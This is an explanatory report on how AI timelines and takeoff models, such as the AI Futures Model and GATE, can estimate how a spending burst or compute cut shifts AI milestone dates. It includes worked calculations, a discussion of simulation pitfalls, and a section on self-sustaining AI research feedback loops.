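The AI Futures Model follows a single leading developer. It takes the developer's workforce and compute from time series the modeller sets in advance and calculates everything else. Training compute and software efficiency together determine effective compute, which determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The resulting supply of human and AI coding labour, together with experiment compute, determines how quickly the developer can run experiments.

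How much the developer learns from its experiments depends on its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls research taste. Experiments and research taste together determine research effort, which raises software efficiency and so feeds back into effective compute. After the Automated Coder, the next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

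Since August 2026, the model has had three ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Its weakness is that nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

The team now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version of the model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028 (own calculation). This version has no input for money, so simulating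 a spending shock requires the full model.

The remaining method uses revenue to help locate the Automated Coder milestone. The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The team extrapolates that relationship and guesses how much revenue a developer would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Higher revenue in the model does not buy more chips, so the compute series doesn't change.

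To simulate a one-year spending increase, the user would therefore raise the developer's compute in the time series for that year, and its workforce too if some of the money went on hiring. The user would have to enter any later investment by hand. Only the leading developer's share of the $10 billion counts. If most of it went to competitors, the model would show almost no effect, even if the leader responded by working faster. The model splits the compute between training, experiments and running AI assistants based on assumptions about how AI companies behave, and does not search for the best split.

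The August version still used time series from December 2025, and one team member had since come to expect higher spending by AI companies. A user should update the series before adding a shock, because a shock set at 5% of the total will be the wrong size if the total is outdated. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, which would matter most for milestones well after the Automated Coder.

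### Baseline dates

*Latest baseline dates for the three models, with older ones for comparison*

| Model and version | Milestone | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 report | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2043 (median) | Davidson |
| Full Takeoff Model, website | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2045 (median) | *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* |
| Full Takeoff Model, newer data | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s (median) | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
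| GATE, median parameters | AGI | 2034 | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| AI Futures Model, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 70% chance by January 2030 | One team member's parameters |

The August revision made the team's forecasts slightly earlier overall. The team member in the last row considered the model overconfident and personally gave a 60% chance. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

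An Automated Coder replaces one company's programmers, while full automation in Epoch AI's model covers every economically useful task, including physical ones. Dates several years apart for these two milestones therefore do not conflict.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a pulse's estimated effect. If research budgets follow the calendar, λ is 0.5 and inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, a pulse in 2026 shifts a 2045 milestone by about a thousandth as much as it shifts a 2030 milestone (own calculation). Someone who ran the Full Takeoff Model with its outdated 2023 settings could therefore wrongly conclude that the pulse had no effect.

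### Setting up the pair

The modeller starts by writing down the shock as a path over time. A convenient form is a percentage increase, d, that changes by a constant factor, f, each year:

extra spending after n years = d × fⁿ × baseline spending

With d at 5% and f at 0.5, spending is 5% higher in the year of the event, 2.5% higher a year later and 1.25% higher the year after that. An f of 0 gives a one-year pulse, and an f of 1 gives a permanent increase. The factor f plays the same role as ε × k in the earlier calculation of how spending leads to more spending. In the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, the modeller has to supply this whole path. If the planner in *GATE* makes a new plan after the event, the modeller should enter only the first year's increase, or the response will be counted twice.

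The modeller removes a past event by dividing recorded spending by 1 + d × fⁿ in each year since the event, and adds a possible future event by multiplying projected spending by the same factor.

The modeller has to calibrate the model once, choosing parameter values that make it match actual history, and use the same values in both runs. This step is especially easy to get wrong in the AI Futures Model, which infers the compute required for an Automated Coder from recent trends.

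Suppose effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, the time horizon has doubled three times a year, and an Automated Coder is nine doublings away. Calibrated to these trends, the model puts the milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute, which will take three years to reach. The modeller then removes a past burst of spending, so that effective compute grew only ninefold a year. If the model is recalibrated, three doublings take a ninefold increase in compute, and the requirement falls to 729 times today's level. If effective compute still grows tenfold a year from now on, the milestone arrives 50 days earlier (own calculation). Removing the spending seems to speed up AI because the recalibration matches the same observed progress to less compute.

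The revenue method has a similar problem. A successful launch can multiply a company's revenue while the underlying AI model barely changes. If the modeller removes that revenue and recalibrates, the link between revenue and capability changes, and the predicted milestone date moves for a reason unrelated to how fast AI is improving.

### Equal random draws

Each of these models has many uncertain parameters. Epoch AI ran the Full Takeoff Model with 10,000 random sets of parameter values. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in its own model. According to METR, changing only the parameter for whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

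The safest way to give both runs in a pair the same draws is to save the drawn values and use them twice. Resetting the random number generator to the same starting point also works, but only if both runs draw their numbers in the same order.

Running more simulations is a poor substitute for pairing runs with and without the event. Suppose arrival dates have a standard deviation of ten years, and a modeller compares the average of 10,000 runs with the event to the average of 10,000 separately drawn runs without it. The standard error of the difference is 52 days, far too large to detect a shift of one or two weeks. Reducing it to three days would take about three million runs of each kind. If the modeller instead pairs the runs and the shifts have a standard deviation of five days, 100 pairs give a standard error of half a day (own calculation).

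Subtracting one median date from the other is also a mistake, even when both runs use the same draws. The table shows three equally likely sets of parameters.

*Arrival dates in three paired runs (own calculation, illustrative figures)*

| Parameters | Without the event | With the event | Date shift |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | 1 March 2029 | 24 February 2029 | 5 days |
| B | 1 June 2032 | 22 April 2032 | 40 days |
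| C | 1 September 2040 | 27 August 2040 | 5 days |
| Median of each column | 1 June 2032 | 22 April 2032 | 5 days |

Subtracting the median dates gives 40 days, but the median shift is 5 days. The 40 days is the shift for parameter set B, which has the middle date. Using fresh draws for the second column could make the error larger. If that column's median were 1 December 2032, the event would appear to have delayed the milestone by six months.

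Subtracting average dates avoids this error, because when both sets of runs use the same draws, the difference between the averages equals the average difference. However, an average date can't be computed when some runs never reach the milestone. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* handles such runs by reporting takeoff length only for runs in which AGI arrives before 2100. In a comparison of dates, that rule could keep a run with the event in which AGI arrives in December 2099, but drop the paired run without the event in which AGI arrives in January 2100. The modeller should keep or drop both runs in a pair together and report how many pairs were dropped.

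The results should include the whole distribution of shifts, for instance the median, the average, and the 10th and 90th percentiles, because a single figure would hide how much the shift depends on the assumptions. In the table above, the average shift is 17 days and the median is 5, so the event matters a great deal under some assumptions and very little under most.

### Time steps and solver errors

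A simulation that moves in steps can miss a small shift. Suppose a model uses steps of a tenth of a year, about 37 days, and records the milestone at the end of the step in which AI reaches it. If the true shift is nine days, the runs with and without the event will usually reach the milestone in the same step, and the recorded shift will be zero. In about a quarter of pairs of runs, the event will move the milestone into the previous step, and the recorded shift will be 37 days. The average over many pairs is still nine days, but the median is zero (own calculation).

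With yearly steps, as in *GATE*, only about one pair in 40 would show any shift, and that shift would be a full year. Epoch AI says users can choose a different step length by rescaling the parameters that involve time. A modeller can also estimate when within a step AI reached the milestone. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate from half the required level to five times the required level over a year, it crosses the threshold 30% of the way through the year. With 1% more effective compute at both ends, the crossing comes about 1.6 days earlier (own calculation). This estimate works well for the milestone, but not for other events that happen in steps, such as wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model. The simplest test is to halve the step length and see whether the shift stays the same.

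Long time steps can also make results from the AI Futures Model less precise. Its website solves the equations on a server, and finer time steps take longer to run. In simulations with a very fast takeoff, the graphs look somewhat like a series of straight lines, so they can't reliably show a shift of a few days.

*GATE*'s search for the planner's best path adds another source of error. The search starts from a guess and gradually improves it by adjusting 800 numbers, five choices for each of 160 simulated years. It stops when further improvement is very small or when it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Two runs can therefore stop at slightly different distances from the true best path, and that difference alone could move the date by more than the event does.

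Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the output changes a lot. A small spending shock is itself a slight change, so this check alone cannot separate a real shift from an error. It is better to solve the baseline, without the shock, several times from different starting guesses. If the arrival date varies by 20 days between those runs, a nine-day shift after a shock can't be distinguished from numerical error.

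The last check is to run the model on cases where the answer is already known. With no shock, the two runs in a pair should give exactly the same date. If the modeller switches off AI's help with research, fixes the growth of all inputs at 2.5-fold a year and permanently raises the level of each by 5%, the milestone should arrive about 19 days earlier, as in the hand calculation. If the result is very different, the modeller probably entered the shock incorrectly.

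## What published simulations of large compute cuts found

The published work closest to a simulated spending burst is a pair of analyses that estimate how much later AI milestones would arrive if developers had far less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models slower growth in OpenAI's compute from about 2028. A 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Model simulates a developer suddenly and permanently losing 90% of its compute.

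### When compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures AI capability by METR's time horizon. A 50% time horizon of one hour means AI succeeds half the time at coding tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

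The derivation assumes that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, A × C. Let φ be the percentage by which Y rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Then

g_Y = φ × (g_C + g_A)

where each g is a growth rate. Algorithms follow the semi-endogenous growth law with experiment compute as the only research input, so in the long run g_A is r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If the developer always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

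g_Y = φ × (1 + r) × g

Both g_Y and g were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so φ must have been constant too. If φ stays constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

Two straight lines on a logarithmic graph can't show that compute caused the progress, since many other things also grew exponentially in those years. The researchers therefore tested one prediction of the theory. Among models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, plotting log time horizon against log compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for every model family.

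They used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the largest with too little data for their size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, the R² rose to 0.949.

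The fitted slope is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long (own calculation). If r is 0.95, as the researchers estimate, the time horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute, close to the ratio of about one in OpenAI's history (own calculation). The slope also implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

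This support is modest because it comes from only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the test decisive, and other theories could also predict a straight line.

### OpenAI's projected slowdown

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the technology news site The Information, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The researchers assumed that growth from 2030 on would stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

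AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would on the trend. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens at the slower rate. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one expected at the start of 2031 arrives three years late (own calculation).

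The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen graph greatly affects the estimated delay. When the researchers let the slope decline as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each further gain in the time horizon takes more compute, so developers have more compute to add at the slower rate.

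Another version of the simulation includes human researchers' contribution to progress. It gives labour two thirds of the weight in research and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year whatever happens to its compute. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, and because a slowdown also affects training, where extra staff can't make up for missing chips. If hiring slows in step with compute, the cut is 50% again.

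Neither version allows AI systems to do the research. With experiment compute as the only research input, better AI researchers could not speed up progress, so the theory rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute and that their forecast would no longer be accurate if such a process began.

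### What the proportional rule implies for a burst

The researchers released a web app that converts any path of compute, in FLOP or dollars, into a path for the time horizon, so a user could enter a burst of spending. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the equation implies that a permanent 5% increase brings every milestone forward by 15 days (own calculation). Both φ and r cancel, as r did in the hand formula. Diminishing returns more than tripled the delay for one-week tasks, but they would affect this shift only by pushing the milestone into years when compute grows more slowly.

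The equation gives a pulse no lasting effect because it ties the time horizon to the current level of compute. When spending returns to its old path, the time horizon does too. This result comes from a simplification, in which the researchers use the long-run growth rate of algorithms and skip the period when algorithms adjust to a change in compute. They justify this by noting that half of the adjustment takes only months when compute grows so quickly. By the growth law, half of the adjustment takes seven months if λ is 1 and 14 months if λ is 0.5, and twice as long if compute growth halves (own calculation). Skipping the adjustment is a tolerable error in a forecast that covers a decade, but not for a pulse, because its whole effect on algorithms occurs during that period.

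The simplified proportional rule fails if compute stops growing. It implies that the time horizon would stop growing too, but under the full growth law, progress only slows.

In runs of the AI Futures Model with parameters that put the Automated Coder in 2030, it arrives in 2039 if training and experiment compute both stop growing at the start of 2027. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year late. A freeze has no immediate effect because researchers keep the compute they already have. They lose only the growth they would have had, and that loss takes time to build up.

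### A sudden tenfold cut

The tenfold cut in the 2026 analysis is more abrupt. The analysis counts three uses of compute as research and development: running experiments, running AI systems that help with research, and training new models. It cuts all three tenfold as soon as AI reaches a milestone, freezes them at the new level, and measures how long AI takes to reach a later milestone. The comparison run freezes the same inputs without cutting them. In the median case, progress is about six times slower after the cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

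To get this result, the analysts had to change how the model calculates effective compute. The Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the original AI Futures Model all use E = A × C, where E is effective compute, A is current algorithmic efficiency and C is the total training compute used so far. This formula has no good way to represent a cut, which changes how much compute the developer can use each year, not how much it has already used.

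If a modeller cut C tenfold, effective compute would also fall tenfold overnight, as if the developer had deleted its best model and had to train a replacement on a tenth of the budget. In reality the developer still has the model and can keep improving it, so modelling the cut this way overstates the slowdown.

A modeller could instead leave the current value of C unchanged and make it grow a tenth as fast. C would then hardly change, but each new algorithm would multiply all of it, including training done years before the algorithm's discovery. Because algorithms account for most of the progress in these models, the cut would slow AI by at most about half. That understates the slowdown, because developers benefit from a new algorithm only after they train a model with it.

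The correction is to apply algorithms only to new training. If U is the compute that goes into training each year, then

dE/dt = A × U

Suppose a developer has used 10²⁷ FLOP for training with A at 1, and its researchers then double A. Under the old method, effective compute immediately doubles to 2 × 10²⁷. Under the new method, it stays at 10²⁷ until the developer trains more, and each additional FLOP counts double. The developer needs another 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 2 × 10²⁷, which takes six months at 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If that rate is cut tenfold, it takes five years, assuming A doesn't improve further (own calculation).

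The two methods give nearly the same results when progress is steady and fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, 90% of it comes from the past year's training, most of which used recent algorithms (own calculation). Their results differ more after a large compute cut, because old training then makes up most of the total for much longer. The AI Futures Model has used the new method since August 2026, and the change made its simulated takeoffs somewhat slower.

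Like *GATE*, the new method treats training as one continuous run. Developers who had to restart from scratch would take far longer with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably slow progress more than the simulation shows.

### The slowdown formula

A short formula approximates the simulated slowdown. Let p be the growth rate of effective compute:

p = A × U / E

If the cut reduces U by a factor of k, p also falls k-fold, because A and E don't change on the day of the cut. Algorithms then keep improving, so each new FLOP adds more effective compute and p partly recovers. If U stays fixed, p settles at g_A, where effective compute and algorithms grow at the same rate.

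Algorithms also improve more slowly, because researchers can run fewer experiments. Suppose research effort, the R^λ in the growth law, falls by a factor of m. Usually m is smaller than k, because losing 90% of the compute reduces researchers' progress by less than 90%.

Now compare the developer that suffered the cut with one that did not, at the point when each reaches the same effective compute. Let N be how many times slower the first developer is, and let a be its algorithmic efficiency divided by the other's. Its algorithms improve m times more slowly because of the lost research effort. They improve more slowly by a further factor of a^β because it has already used up more of the easy ideas:

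N = m × a^β

Rearranging the definition of p gives E = A × U / p. Since E is the same for both developers, while U is k times lower after the cut and p is N times lower, a must equal k / N. Substituting this into the equation for N gives

**N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))**

If β is close to zero, ideas get only slightly harder to find, and N is close to m. The developer can make up for its smaller training runs with better algorithms, so only the loss of research effort slows it down. If β is very large, algorithms barely improve beyond a certain point, and N approaches k. The developer has to replace almost every missing FLOP of training, which takes almost k times as long.

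For example, if a tenfold cut (k = 10) reduces research effort fourfold (m = 4) and β is 1, then N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. Right after the cut, effective compute grows ten times more slowly and algorithms improve four times more slowly. Both slowdowns then converge to a factor of 6.3. At each level of capability, the developer's algorithms are 10 / 6.3 = 1.6 times as efficient as they would have been without the cut, which partly compensates for the missing compute.

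*How many times slower progress becomes after a tenfold compute cut (own calculation from the formula)*

| Fall in research effort (m) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 6-fold | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

These values cover nearly the same range as the simulations. The published interval reflects uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving today and about how strongly research depends on experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The capability level at which the cut happens matters less. With the other parameters at their medians, the slowdown varies only from 5.2 to about 6 as that level changes. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown across simulations is about 5.

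### From a slowdown factor to a date shift

A slowdown factor of six cannot simply be scaled down to estimate the effect of a small burst, partly because it compares two developers whose compute has stopped growing. With the exponents from the worked example, the formula implies that a lasting 5% increase in compute makes progress about 4% faster. A milestone that would have taken five years with frozen compute then arrives 70 days sooner. In an industry whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the same 5% increase brings the milestone forward by only about 19 days (own calculation).

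Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses one example to show how compute growth shortens the delay from a cut. An AI laboratory would normally take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts. Its compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it receives. Halving research's share of compute therefore slows progress by a factor of 1.4 at any given date and capability. This would delay the more capable AI by 7.5 months if the laboratory's compute were fixed, but by only 4.1 months with growing compute, because the slowed laboratory reaches the later stages at later dates, when it has more chips.

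Gan's equation also works for increases. If research gets 5% more compute for the whole 18 months, the laboratory finishes about eight days early. An increase in only the first six months saves about two days, and one in only the last six months saves almost four (own calculation). The later increase saves more time because 5% of a larger stock is more compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. In their example of a company's compute use, this work takes up 64% of the total, so the cap would be a 4.3-fold cut. For a lasting cut of that size, the hand formula gives a delay of about 13 months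 if compute grows fourfold a year, or 19 months if it grows 2.5-fold (own calculation).

The agreement is loose, and the 64% is only an illustration, but the agreement suggests scaling lasting changes in a growing industry logarithmically. On a log scale, a 5% increase is 3.4% of the size of the 4.3-fold cut, so if the cut delays AI's arrival by a year, the increase brings it forward by about 12 days. Scaling by simple percentages would give 24 days, because the cut removes 77% of the compute (own calculation).

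Both main studies concern lasting changes, so logarithms don't help estimate the effect of a temporary pulse. The table shows how much a year of 5% more training would shift AI arrival dates if the pulse funded no extra research.

*Date shift from 5% more training compute for one year (own calculation; yearly training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold)*

| Time from end of pulse to milestone | Today's algorithms applied to all past training | Algorithms applied only to new training |
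|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.8 days | 7.0 days |
| 1 year | 1.5 days | 0.7 days |
| 3 years | 2 hours | 10 minutes |

The newer method gives a slightly larger shift at first but a much smaller one later. In that method, the extra training loses value as algorithms improve, because the developer ran it with old ones. With either method, little of the effect remains after three years, which matches the assumption in the hand formula for a pulse.

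### Cuts and increases are not mirror images

The slowdown formula assumes that a given percentage change in compute always changes research effort by the same percentage. This is a reasonable approximation for a 5% change, whatever the true relationship, but it can be badly wrong for a tenfold change, especially if researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other.

*Research input after a change in experiment compute, with the number of researchers unchanged (own calculation; equal weights on compute and labour)*

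| Change in compute | Constant elasticity (σ = 1) | Poor replacements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cut | falls 3.2-fold | falls 5.5-fold |
| 5% increase | rises 2.5% | rises 2.4% |
| Tenfold increase | rises 3.2-fold | rises 1.8-fold |

When σ is 0.5, research is limited by a shortage of chips after a large cut in compute and by a shortage of researchers after a large increase. Using the tenfold cut to estimate how strongly research input responds to compute would therefore overstate the effect of a 5% increase, giving a rise of 3.7% instead of 2.4% (own calculation).

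Delays also have no upper limit, while gains can't exceed the time remaining. If arrival is a year away, slowing progress sixfold delays it by five years, but speeding progress up sixfold brings it forward by only ten months. The difference is much smaller for modest changes. In Gan's example, halving research compute delays arrival by 4.1 months, and doubling it brings arrival forward by 3.6 months (own calculation).

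A more practical difference is that supply limits a burst of spending but not a cut. A developer can switch off nine tenths of its chips in a day, but it can't add chips that nobody has made. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy among the limits that may soon slow the growth of inputs to AI research, and all of them apply to a burst. The studies of cuts also start from a change in compute, whereas a product launch changes spending. With *GATE*'s adjustment costs, 5% more spending bought only about 2% more new computing power, so a modeller who entered the launch as 5% more compute would overstate its effect by more than half.

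Investors may also increase their funding in jumps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase in compute at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund roughly a tenfold increase at a time and check the returns before funding the next. If so, a launch shortly before one of these decisions could bring in a lot of money, while the same launch shortly afterwards might have little effect until the next decision.

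## How AI that does AI research changes the shift

The hand calculations so far have left out AI's own contribution to research, which is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates more and more of its AI development to its models, though none can yet design and build a successor alone. Better AI adds to research input, which improves algorithms, which in turn make AI better. A burst of spending that speeds up this loop might move a milestone by more than the money alone would.

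### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. This requires that making algorithms 1% better raises the amount of improvement per year by more than 1%, so that the growth rate rises.

Better algorithms affect later improvement in two ways. They leave fewer easy ideas to find, and they make AI a better researcher. To get the strength of a loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it, and then one adds up the loops. With the growth law used earlier, the condition is

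(1 − β) + λ × ρ × κ > 1

Here κ is the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% better algorithms, and ρ is the percentage gain in research input from 1% more capability. Since r is λ/β, this simplifies to

**r × ρ × κ > 1**

The product on the left is the strength of the loop. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises research input by ρ × κ percent, which eventually improves algorithms by another r × ρ × κ percent. If that second improvement is more than 1%, each round of gains is larger than the one before.

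More capable AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips for training still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect such loops to be slower, but it may not be weak. Ten times more training compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a gain of that size has accompanied a tenfold rise in the leading developer's revenue. If revenue caused all spending on training, and capability caused all growth in revenue, this loop alone would have a strength of about 1 (own calculation). Both assumptions overstate the loop's strength. Customers also take time to adopt a product that already works, and investors still finance most of the laboratories' spending.

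### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a one-point gain on the index takes about 15% more effective compute. They set r at 1, so finding 15% better algorithms takes about 15% more research input. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

They compare this with Anthropic's experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56 (own calculation).

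The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also covers only people's work, which is one part of research input. With the twofold speedup that Kokotajlo assumes for programmers, the gain is only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If productivity had risen only 1.6-fold over the first ten of the 16 points, the gain per point over the last six would already have reached the threshold (own calculation).

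The threshold also depends on r. Sixfold yearly progress implies an r of 1.6, which lowers the threshold to about 9%, almost exactly the observed figure. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself (own calculation). In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

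Extra spending does not by itself make the loop stronger. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research speeds up AI without affecting whether gains amplify themselves. Likewise, hiring 5% more researchers raises R but leaves r, ρ and κ unchanged. A launch could change ρ if it persuaded laboratories to hand more of their research to AI.

### Early and late gains

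Suppose the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the time needed to reach a given level. Written for effective compute, it is

T = ∫ dE / f(E)

where f(E) is the speed of progress at level E, and the integral runs from today's level to the milestone. An event that raises effective compute by 5% lets developers skip a small piece of this integral. The time saved is however long that piece would have taken, so the same gain saves less time when progress is fast.

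In the example below, effective compute grows tenfold a year at first. One milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and a later one needs a million times. With the loop off, budgets rise just fast enough to keep progress steady. Each tenfold gain in effective compute raises the pace of progress by 10% if the loop is weak and by 50% if it is strong. These figures are close to what Davidson and Houlden's model gives for software after full automation, with an r of 1.2 for the weak loop and 2.5 for the strong one.

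*Days saved by a 5% gain in effective compute (own calculation, illustrative figures)*

| | Loop off | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Years to the first milestone | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Years to the later milestone | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Gain made today | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Gain made just before the first milestone | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Gain made just before the later milestone | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

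A gain made today saves 7.7 days in every column, because a head start stays the same length when later inputs depend on capability. The strong loop brings the later milestone almost four years closer with or without the event, so it doesn't change the date shift.

But a constant lead in days becomes a growing lead in capability. With the strong loop, the run with the event starts 5% ahead in effective compute, is 18% ahead when it reaches the first milestone, and is 70% ahead when it reaches the later one (own calculation). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that as progress speeds up, a company a few months behind a rival faces a widening gap.

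The one-year 5% pulse of research from the hand calculation saves about nine days whether progress is fast or slow, so a late burst of research does not lose value in the same way as a late gain in effective compute. But a fixed sum such as $10 billion is a smaller percentage of a later, larger budget. And if less than a year remains before the milestone, only part of a one-year burst can help.

### When chips and staff follow the calendar

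Suppose chips and human researchers, the outside inputs, grow 2.5-fold a year on a fixed timetable, while AI adds to research in proportion to some power of its capability. If λ is 0.5 and all progress comes from algorithms, the lead from a one-year pulse shrinks by 37% a year, the same rate as without AI researchers.

The growth law explains this because it can be rearranged to put everything that depends on algorithms, including AI's help with research, on one side and everything that depends on the date on the other. The pulse changes only the side with the date, so the strength of the loop affects the shift only through the arrival date. If AI's help with research brings a milestone from five years away to three, a 5% pulse moves it by 2.3 days instead of 0.9 (own calculation).

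For a lasting increase, the hand formula still applies. If outside inputs are permanently 5% higher, the lead approaches 19 days however strong the loop is. But a strong loop may bring the milestone so close that algorithms don't have time to respond fully. If the milestone is two years away, the lead is about 12 days (own calculation).

Once AI does all the research, extra chips have a double effect, because they can run more AI researchers and better software gets more out of each chip. If research input grows as fast as compute and software combined, then

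g_A = r × (g_C + g_A), so g_A = r / (1 − r) × g_C

When r is 0.5, each doubling of compute leads to one doubling of software. Davidson has used this case to explain the interaction, assuming that compute has recently driven half of AI progress. Compute growth alone then adds half a year's worth of progress per year, or a full year's worth if the software it leads to is included. When r is 0.8, each doubling of compute leads to four doublings of software (own calculation).

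With r at 1 or above, software progress does not settle at a steady rate. Davidson's rough guess is that tripling compute would then make progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of 12. But Davidson doubts that the extra compute would carry progress much further, because returns fall as software approaches its limits. After 12 months, the total might be 11 years of progress instead of ten.

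By the same reasoning, 5% more compute would make progress 3% to 5% faster. A milestone a year away would then arrive about 11 to 17 days sooner (own calculation).

### What limits the loop

Even a strong loop may weaken as software improves. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily with each doubling of software and reaches zero when software can't improve any further. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after one sixth of the possible doublings, and progress starts to slow. If r starts at 2.5, progress speeds up for the first three fifths of the doublings (own calculation).

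**Remaining human tasks.** In most models, enough poor researchers can replace a good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption by splitting research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, laboratories have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

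Tadepalli estimates each return by comparing growth in efficiency or capability with growth in research staff. To estimate capability growth, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI can't yet do. The return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns need to be above 1, which happens in 49% of random draws.

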